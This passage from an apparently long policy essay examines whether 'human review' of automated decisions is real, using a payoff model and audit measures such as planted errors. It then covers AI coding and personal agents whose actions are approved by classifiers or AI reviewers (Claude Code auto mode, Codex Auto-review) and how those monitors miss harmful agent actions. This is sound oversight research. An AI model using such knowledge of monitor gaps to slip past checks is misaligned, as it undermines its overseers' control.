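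The argument also assumes that people treat silence with enough suspicion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which one player chose whether to reveal information to another. Informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough when nothing was revealed, unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the players who withheld information correctly judged how the others would react.

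Job candidates rarely find out whether anyone read their application, so they get almost no such feedback and are likely to stay too trusting. An article on VoxEU, which publishes economists' summaries of their research, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. A law can do this by requiring a statement about review in every rejection letter, or by attaching a legal consequence to silence, as Colorado's draft presumption of material influence does.

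### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of a disclosure that changed conduct. Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, customers had begun to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20%. They concluded that restaurants had become cleaner, not just that diners had moved to the clean ones.

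The health result has not held up. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with better data and found the same apparent improvement in other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness there would have fallen anyway.

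The remaining evidence is the higher inspection scores and the customers' response. Higher scores are weaker evidence of clean kitchens than they seem, because an inspector may score more generously when one point separates an A from a B. A regulator that graded employers on how often managers override their hiring software would face the same problem. An employer's grade could rise while job candidates were no better off, so someone would also have to count the wrongful rejections.

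An inspector visits a restaurant's kitchen and grades it, and the restaurant must post the grade. The no-review notices that lawmakers have considered so far rely instead on the deployer's own account.

### When a false claim pays

Whether an employer tells the truth about a rejection depends on four amounts:

- *b* is what the employer gains if people believe that someone reviewed the decision. The gain may come from goodwill, fewer appeals or lighter legal duties.
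- *k* is the cost of a real review, less whatever the employer saves through the errors it catches.
- *p* is the probability that someone proves a false claim of review.
- *F* is what the employer then loses, in fines and in trust.

A deployer that honestly labels a decision "unreviewed" earns 0, which is the baseline. If it falsely claims a review, it earns *b* − *pF*, and if it really reviews the decision, it earns *b* − *k*. The table uses invented figures in pounds per decision, with *b* = 4 and *F* = 200.

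| Chance of exposure (*p*) | Cost of review (*k*) | Honest label | False claim | Real review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 0 | 2 | −2 | False claim |
| 3% | 6 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Honest label |
| 1% | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | False claim |
| 3% | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | Real review |

With these figures, an employer expects to lose less by falsely claiming review than by admitting there was none whenever the chance of exposure is below *b*/*F*, or 2%. Real review is the cheapest option only if its cost, *k*, is less than both *b*, the cost of honest disclosure, and *pF*, the expected cost of lying.

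A larger disclosure penalty raises *b*, because an employer then loses more by admitting that a decision was unreviewed. Suppose *b* doubles to 8 while review still costs 6. At a 1% chance of exposure, an employer earns 6 by falsely claiming review and 2 by actually reviewing. At 5%, it loses 2 by lying and still earns 2 by reviewing. Public distaste for unreviewed decisions therefore encourages real review if enforcement exposes enough false claims, and otherwise encourages more lying.

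If candidates who hear nothing tend to assume that someone read their application, an employer might earn 2 by saying nothing, and there would be no false statement to punish. At a 3% chance of exposure, an employer with costly review would then say nothing rather than use the honest label. A fine for false claims of review can't prevent that on its own, so the law also has to require a statement in every case.

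An investigator who shows that managers clicked through one batch of rejections has usually shown it for all of them, so the chance of exposure applies more to the practice than to any single letter. In the earlier example of 9,400 unread rejections, a loss of £200 each comes to £1.88 million, which the employer has to weigh against the chance of one successful investigation. Schilke and Reimann warn that if enforcement is weak, employers who comply will carry the burden of disclosure while others avoid it.

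*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) analyses a similar choice for people who post on a platform. They can make content without AI, use AI and label it, or use AI and hide it. Viewers discount content labelled as AI-made, more on some subjects than on others. They discount content further if the platform catches its creators hiding their use of AI.

In one of the paper's illustrations, the platform detects 60% of hidden AI content, and exposure cuts its value by a further 20%. With no other penalty, the paper's equations imply that people who use AI will disclose it only if their audience values labelled content at more than 77% of its unlabelled worth, so those whose audiences dislike AI most are the most tempted to hide it. Adding a penalty equal to a fifth of the unlabelled worth lowers the threshold to 54%.

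In this model, the platform sets the penalty, *F*, to maximise its own profit. When AI content becomes valuable enough, the most profitable penalty is zero, and the platform tolerates undisclosed AI use. Something similar could happen if an industry body policed claims of human review on behalf of the employers that make them. Whoever sets the penalty must want the claims to be true, and investigators need a way to distinguish real review from merely clicking through.

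### Measuring review

Four measures can show whether people at an approval step examine the cases. An auditor needs more than one, because a deployer can manipulate each.

#### Time per case

Most case-handling software already records when someone opens and closes a file. The auditor also needs to know how long a proper review takes, and can find out by timing careful reviewers on a sample. Naito states the basic constraint as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of cases, *L* is the time one proper review takes and *C* is the time available. If *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, some cases must get too little attention.

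If a manager spent too little time on a file to have read it, an auditor can reject the claim that the manager reviewed it. A longer time doesn't prove review, because the manager may have opened the file and done something else. Staff who know that the software flags approvals under two minutes will soon leave each file open for two minutes. Logs of which pages someone opened are harder to fake, though a person can also scroll without reading. The auditor should ask for the time spent on each case, because an average doesn't show which cases were rushed.

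#### Overrides compared with errors

To interpret an override rate, the auditor needs the system's error rate, and can estimate it by having independent experts judge a random sample of outputs before the usual reviewers review them. Dividing the override rate by the error rate gives the largest share of errors the reviewers could have caught, which they reach only if every override corrected a mistake.

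A deployer can raise its override rate by setting a quota. Suppose a clerk reviews 400 software decisions, 5% of which are wrong, and must change 20. If the clerk picks the 20 at random, about one change will correct an error and 19 will make a correct decision wrong. A clerk can also make harmless changes, such as rewording a reason, that the software counts as overrides. The auditor should therefore count only changes to the outcome, and have experts judge a sample of the overrides.

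#### A judgement recorded before the AI's output

When reviewers judge a case before they see the software's proposal, they leave a record that they formed a view. This order can also reduce automation bias. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) treats independence as a property of a pair, such as a system and its checker, and points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it.

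A reviewer can defeat this check by entering "reject" every time and changing it when the software disagrees, or by getting the software's score from a colleague. The records can reveal both. If two careful reviewers agree on 90% of cases, a reviewer whose first judgements match the software's 99.6% of the time has probably seen its scores.

Blind judgement, in which the reviewer decides without seeing the software's proposal, saves no time, so a deployer may use it only on a sample of cases. Reviewers can identify those cases by the missing proposal and may take care over them alone. The sample therefore measures how well people can review, but not how well they usually do.

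#### Planted errors

In a planted-error test, the auditor adds cases with known errors to the queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. The test measures the reviewers' usual behaviour, provided that they can't recognise the planted cases. The deployer must be able to withdraw any cases the reviewers miss before they affect anyone.

Managers can manipulate the test by warning staff, running it on a quiet day, giving it to their best reviewer or choosing mistakes that anyone would notice, so an outsider should choose the errors and the dates. The planted errors should also be rare. Planting fifty in one day's queue of 400 would make errors far more common than usual, and reviewers would then catch a larger share of them than they normally do, which is known as the prevalence effect.

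The system's own errors may be harder for a checker to detect than planted ones. Ghanem suggests dividing the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by its miss rate on errors that someone planted independently. A ratio of 1 means the system and the checker fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to miss the same things.

For example, suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. The software makes errors in 1% of the easy cases and 9% of the hard ones, and the reviewer misses 20% of the errors in easy cases and 80% of those in hard cases. If the auditor plants errors evenly across easy and hard cases, the reviewer misses 50% of them. But 90% of the software's own errors are in hard cases, so the reviewer misses 74% of the software's errors, about 1.5 times the rate for planted ones. An auditor can reduce this problem by planting real mistakes that the software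 made in the past.

A regulator could run a version of the test from outside. It would need a mistake that the employer's software is known to make but any reader would spot, such as overlooking a qualification in an unusual file format. It could then send ten applications that should succeed but that the software would wrongly reject. A reviewer who catches 80% of such mistakes would reverse about eight of the rejections, while one who catches 12% would reverse about one. If all ten were rejected with letters stating that a recruiter had read them, the regulator would have good reason to doubt the letters. A few tests of this kind each year could raise the chance of exposure well above the 2% at which lying stopped being worthwhile in the example.

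### Classifying one desk

A clerk at a hypothetical travel insurer approves decisions that software proposes on claims. The clerk handles 400 cases in a seven-hour day, or one every 63 seconds. Over a month of 20 working days, the clerk overrides 32 of 8,000 decisions, or 0.4%. Independent experts have judged 400 of the software's proposals and found 20 wrong, or 5%. During the month, an auditor also plants 50 errors, and the clerk catches six.

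The time log alone is reason to doubt that the clerk read all 400 files. If a careful colleague needs six minutes to read a file, 400 files take 40 hours. At that pace, the clerk could have read at most 70 in a seven-hour day.

The number of overrides also suggests that reviewers caught few mistakes. At a 5% error rate, the month's decisions contained about 400 mistakes, so 32 overrides could have corrected at most 8% of them. The 5% estimate comes from 20 errors in a sample of 400, which is consistent with a true rate from about 3.3% to 7.6%. The maximum share corrected would be 12% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one.

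The desk caught six of 50 planted errors, or 12%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. The difference between 12% and 8% may be due to chance, or the planted errors may have been slightly easier to see. Both figures suggest that the desk misses most mistakes.

The deployer should therefore classify the desk as a nominal approval step. The clerk may still have reviewed some cases. The same figures would result if the clerk glanced at every file, or if the clerk read 60 files a day properly and clicked through the other 340 in about 11 seconds each. Catching 80% of the errors in those 60 files, which are 15% of the total, would mean catching 12% overall. The time spent on each case would show which happened. If it was the second, and the clerk's notes supported it, the insurer could truthfully tell 60 customers a day that a person had reviewed their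 claim.

Without such records, the insurer has no basis for saying so to anyone, except perhaps the customers whose decisions the clerk changed. An invented notice to the others might read:

> Software decided your claim. A staff member approved the decision but did not examine your file closely enough for us to call it a review. If you reply to this message, a claims officer who has not seen the software's decision will read your whole file within ten days.

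The regulator needs the evidence as well:

> Staff at this desk approved 8,000 decisions last month, spending an average of 63 seconds on each, and changed 0.4% of them. We estimate that 5% of the software's decisions are wrong (range 3.3% to 7.6%). An outside auditor planted 50 errors, and staff caught 6 of them (12%, range 5% to 24%). We count every decision that staff approved unchanged as unreviewed.

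The insurer should decide before the test what result would let it claim human review. It might require the low end of the estimated range for the share of planted errors caught to be above 50%, which means catching about 33 of 50. The 50% threshold is a judgement, and a regulator might want a higher one for serious decisions. A pass would be better evidence about the desk as a whole than about any one file, so the insurer would still need the case records before telling a particular customer that someone had read theirs.

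To reach that standard, the insurer would probably need about six clerks, who together could read for 42 hours a day, enough to cover the 40 hours of work. By Naito's formula, if the number of claims grew by 30% a year, the clerks would fall behind after about ten weeks. Doubling their number would delay this by another 2.6 years. The insurer should repeat the tests whenever the workload rises, and change the notice if the desk no longer passes.

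## What AI companies tell people about actions no one approved

The insurer had to time its clerk and plant errors to find out whether anyone reviewed its claims. The maker of an AI agent can often find this out more easily, because the software's records show when an agent acted without asking anyone. The company can then tell the user, the people who receive the agent's messages or code, and the public, though at present users learn the most.

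### What users of coding agents learn

Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 as an optional preview. *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the mode's classifier might still allow some risky actions, and recommended using the mode where a mistake could do little damage. In August the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and in late October it began extending the default to most other Claude apps.

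Users who had never chosen a mode get a notice inside the product. Those who had chosen a different one may see one prompt asking whether to switch. Anyone can change modes with a keyboard shortcut or a menu, unless an administrator has fixed one mode for the whole organisation. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a screen to ask on, it stops the job instead.

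Users therefore learn once that they no longer approve each action, and afterwards hear mainly about the actions the classifier blocks. The short notice may also lead them to expect more checking than takes place. In its October update, Anthropic told users that an automated check reviews Claude's actions. In a technical account of the original design, it explained that Claude could read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a classifier check. If that is still true, neither a person nor a machine checks those edits before they take effect. This is sensible for changes that are easy to undo, but someone who reads only the notice wouldn't know about it.

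Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar mode called Auto-review. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands but can't reach the internet. It asks permission to do anything outside the sandbox. In Auto-review mode, a second AI agent answers those requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the two modes differ with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use.

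| What happens to the action | Manual approval | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs inside the sandbox without approval | 9,280 | 9,280 |
| An AI reviewer settles it without asking the user | 0 | 717 |
| The user has to decide | 720 | 3 |

Even under "manual approval", about 93% of the actions went ahead without anyone approving them. A user who took the name literally would overestimate their own involvement.

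Users of the ChatGPT desktop app have to enable Auto-review in the settings, where OpenAI warns that it can make mistakes, and then select it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the feature, Codex stops and warns the user after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer may deny it again. Codex also keeps transcripts of the reviews on the user's computer, which comes close to disclosure for each action, but only for users who look for them.

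Other companies ask for the user's approval at different points. Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, checks each action automatically and shows the user an approval card for a minority of them, as xAI's *Use Grok Bot* explains. The agent from Mistral, a French company, asks before it changes anything in an outside system, but Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes an "Always allow" button that stops it asking about that type of action for the rest of the session. In ChatGPT, a company can build workspace agents for a whole team. By default, a person must approve any change these agents make, but OpenAI lets the agent's builder change this, and colleagues who use the agent later may not know which setting the builder chose.

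### When the work reaches someone else

Some users approve actions themselves when those actions affect other people. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed several of Anthropic's customers. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all the code he writes. When Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he turns auto mode off and checks each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, a manager at Garner Health, has configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Anthropic picked these customers for a promotional article, so they may be more careful than most. Unless Zhou says he checked a review, his colleagues can't distinguish it from one that a less careful engineer sent unread.

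Personal agents raise the same problem for people who have never used a coding tool. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots, which work in the background across a user's apps, ask for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user recently bought and starts a refund request once the user approves. Reynar (2026), who sells rival software, retells another of OpenAI's examples in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*. A dot noticed that an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved.

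In both examples the user approved something, but ChatGPT's settings for connected apps don't always require that. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", which is available for some individual apps. The page explains at length when a user has to approve an email but contains nothing about telling the recipient, so it's unclear whether a dot's emails carry their own notice. ChatGPT can also send texts through Apple's Messages app, and Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that users can approve each one or have ChatGPT send them automatically.

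Meta's agent, Muse, similarly lets users decide whether it may only read their email or also send it, according to Fast Company Middle East. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi adds that a second agent, Sentinel, halts emails, purchases and money transfers so that the user can approve them. These controls inform the user, but they don't determine whether the recipient of an email learns that Muse wrote it, or that the user approved it after a glance.

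Meta does tell recipients in a different product, labeling replies "generated by AI" when a business uses its AI to answer customers in a chat. Labeling is easier there because Meta runs the app on both sides of the conversation. But an agent can also identify itself in an ordinary email, and some already do.

In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes a September 2026 email from an agent called Christopher, which criticised the marketing of a publishing tool and offered to write a memo about it. The email disclosed that its author was AI, but Kgomo still didn't know whether a person had used software to contact him or the software had done so on its own. He also wondered who would take responsibility if he replied. He reproduces another email, sent to the researcher Toby Ord by a self-described AI journalist, which mentioned that a human operator reviews publication decisions. That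 applied to any article that might follow, but Ord couldn't tell from it whether the operator had read the email.

An AI label therefore leaves out what the recipient may most want to know, and the agent's software could often supply it. An invented notice might read:

> Dana's AI agent wrote and sent this message. Dana did not see it first. If you need an answer from Dana herself, you can write "for Dana" in your reply.

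If Dana had tapped a button to send the message, the notice should say only that she approved it, because the software has no record of whether she read it.

The sender's name can also help recipients recognize messages from an agent. OpenAI describes a personal dot as "an extension of you", so its messages may well look like the user's own. Reynar reports that OpenAI is also testing specialist dots, which companies set up, each with its own identity and login details. If an email came from an account that was clearly an agent's, the recipient would at least know who sent it.

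Purchases get stricter approval. According to OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу* (2026), the Ukrainian edition of its release notes, a dot that pays through ChatGPT Wallet first shows the user the shop, the items, the total and the card. The user then authorises the payment, for example with a face or fingerprint scan. A scan can be as quick as any other click, but people have an obvious reason to check the total before paying. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* reports that the payments company Stripe covers the Muse agent under its warranties and return policy in case Muse buys the wrong thing. Whether anyone read the order matters less if mistakes are easy to reverse.

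### Labels on AI-written code

Programmers save their work as commits, each of which bundles some changes with a short message. A coding agent can add a co-author tag, which is a line in that message that names it as a second contributor. The tag can't show whether anyone reviewed the change, because a programmer normally creates the commit before the review. The same tag could appear on a change that the programmer read line by line, only tested, or accepted unread. A missing tag is weak evidence that no agent contributed, since the programmer can delete the line before sharing the code.

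Projects usually record reviews separately. A programmer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the shared code, and a colleague clicks to approve it. That click raises the same doubts as the hiring manager's. At OpenAI, an AI system also reviews every pull request automatically, and in *Review pull requests faster* the company offers this service to other teams as an extra check before a human approves the merge. Someone who later reads that a change "passed review" may not know whether a person, a machine or both looked at it.

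A better label would name the tool that wrote the code, the automated checks it passed, and the person, if any, who read the whole change. The Linux kernel project already has a separate "Reviewed-by" line, where a named person vouches that they reviewed a change.

The label should also distinguish the agent's steps from the finished work. Zhou once started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Adobe runs agents in auto mode to update its pricing pages, and its engineers receive the finished changes for review. No one approved the individual steps in these cases, but a person could still read the result before it took effect, so the label "No one approved this" would be misleading about the code.

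A company that merges AI-written code without anyone reading it should disclose that separately, and could publish how often it later has to repair the code. Suppose that 2% of unread changes need repair, compared with 1% of similar changes that someone read. Reading 1,000 changes for 20 minutes each would take 333 hours and prevent about ten faults, or one for every 33 hours of reading. The company could then reasonably skip the reading where a fault takes less time than that to fix. The comparison has to use similar changes because programmers are more likely to skip reviewing simple ones.

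### What companies publish in total

The public must rely on the totals that companies release. Anthropic has published its study with paid testers, the approval rate for permission prompts, and figures on how people avoid the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. OpenAI has published the breakdown of 10,000 actions. It also reports that more than half of its staff's use of the Codex desktop app goes through Auto-review, measured by the amount of text the model processes.

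Many of these figures measure convenience and are hard to compare. Vorwerck writes that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Trębacz and colleagues write that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. The first figure covers all Claude Code use, including by people who don't use auto mode, while the second compares two modes of Codex.

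OpenAI's breakdown also doesn't show how many of the AI reviewer's 713 approvals were mistakes. In a test on invented cases, the reviewer denied 90% of the actions in which an agent had gone harmfully beyond its instructions. If it does as well in real use, and if all seven of its denials were correct, it let through a little under one harmful action in the 10,000. That rate may be low for a single user, but it would mean about 7,500 harmful actions in every 100 million. OpenAI could replace this guess with a measurement by having people examine a random sample of the approved actions and publishing the result.

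None of these totals separates actions that affect only the user from those that affect other people. For email, a company could report how many messages its agents sent, how many a user approved, how long the approval card stayed on the screen, and how many recipients complained.

### Reasons to say more or less

Companies mostly justify their approval modes as a way to reduce interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues argue that users who have to answer too many prompts switch the restrictions off, write rules that allow almost anything, or approve commands they don't understand. OpenAI similarly says it tuned its code reviewer to raise fewer false alarms because people bypass safety tools that are slow or noisy.

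These are good reasons not to ask a user about 720 actions, but much weaker reasons against a log, a monthly total or a line at the end of an email, which don't make the user wait. The worry about noise also applies to recipients, who may ignore a notice if every message has one, or trust unmarked messages too much if only some do.

Commercial pressure probably matters too. Because of the disclosure penalty, users might prefer an agent that doesn't mention itself, and the first company to add a notice could lose customers to its rivals. Some users would also object on privacy grounds, since a notice that Dana didn't see a message reveals something about how she works. Her client could answer that he needs to know this before he acts on the message.

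Both Anthropic and OpenAI accept that users need to know the limits of automatic approval. Anthropic published its classifier's failures, and OpenAI says in its documentation that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. Recipients have a similar interest in knowing these limits but fewer ways to protect themselves, because they can't open the log or change the agent's settings. Disclosure could most simply start with messages that an agent sends automatically. The company's records would show that it never asked anyone to approve them, so it wouldn't have to judge how carefully anyone had read them.
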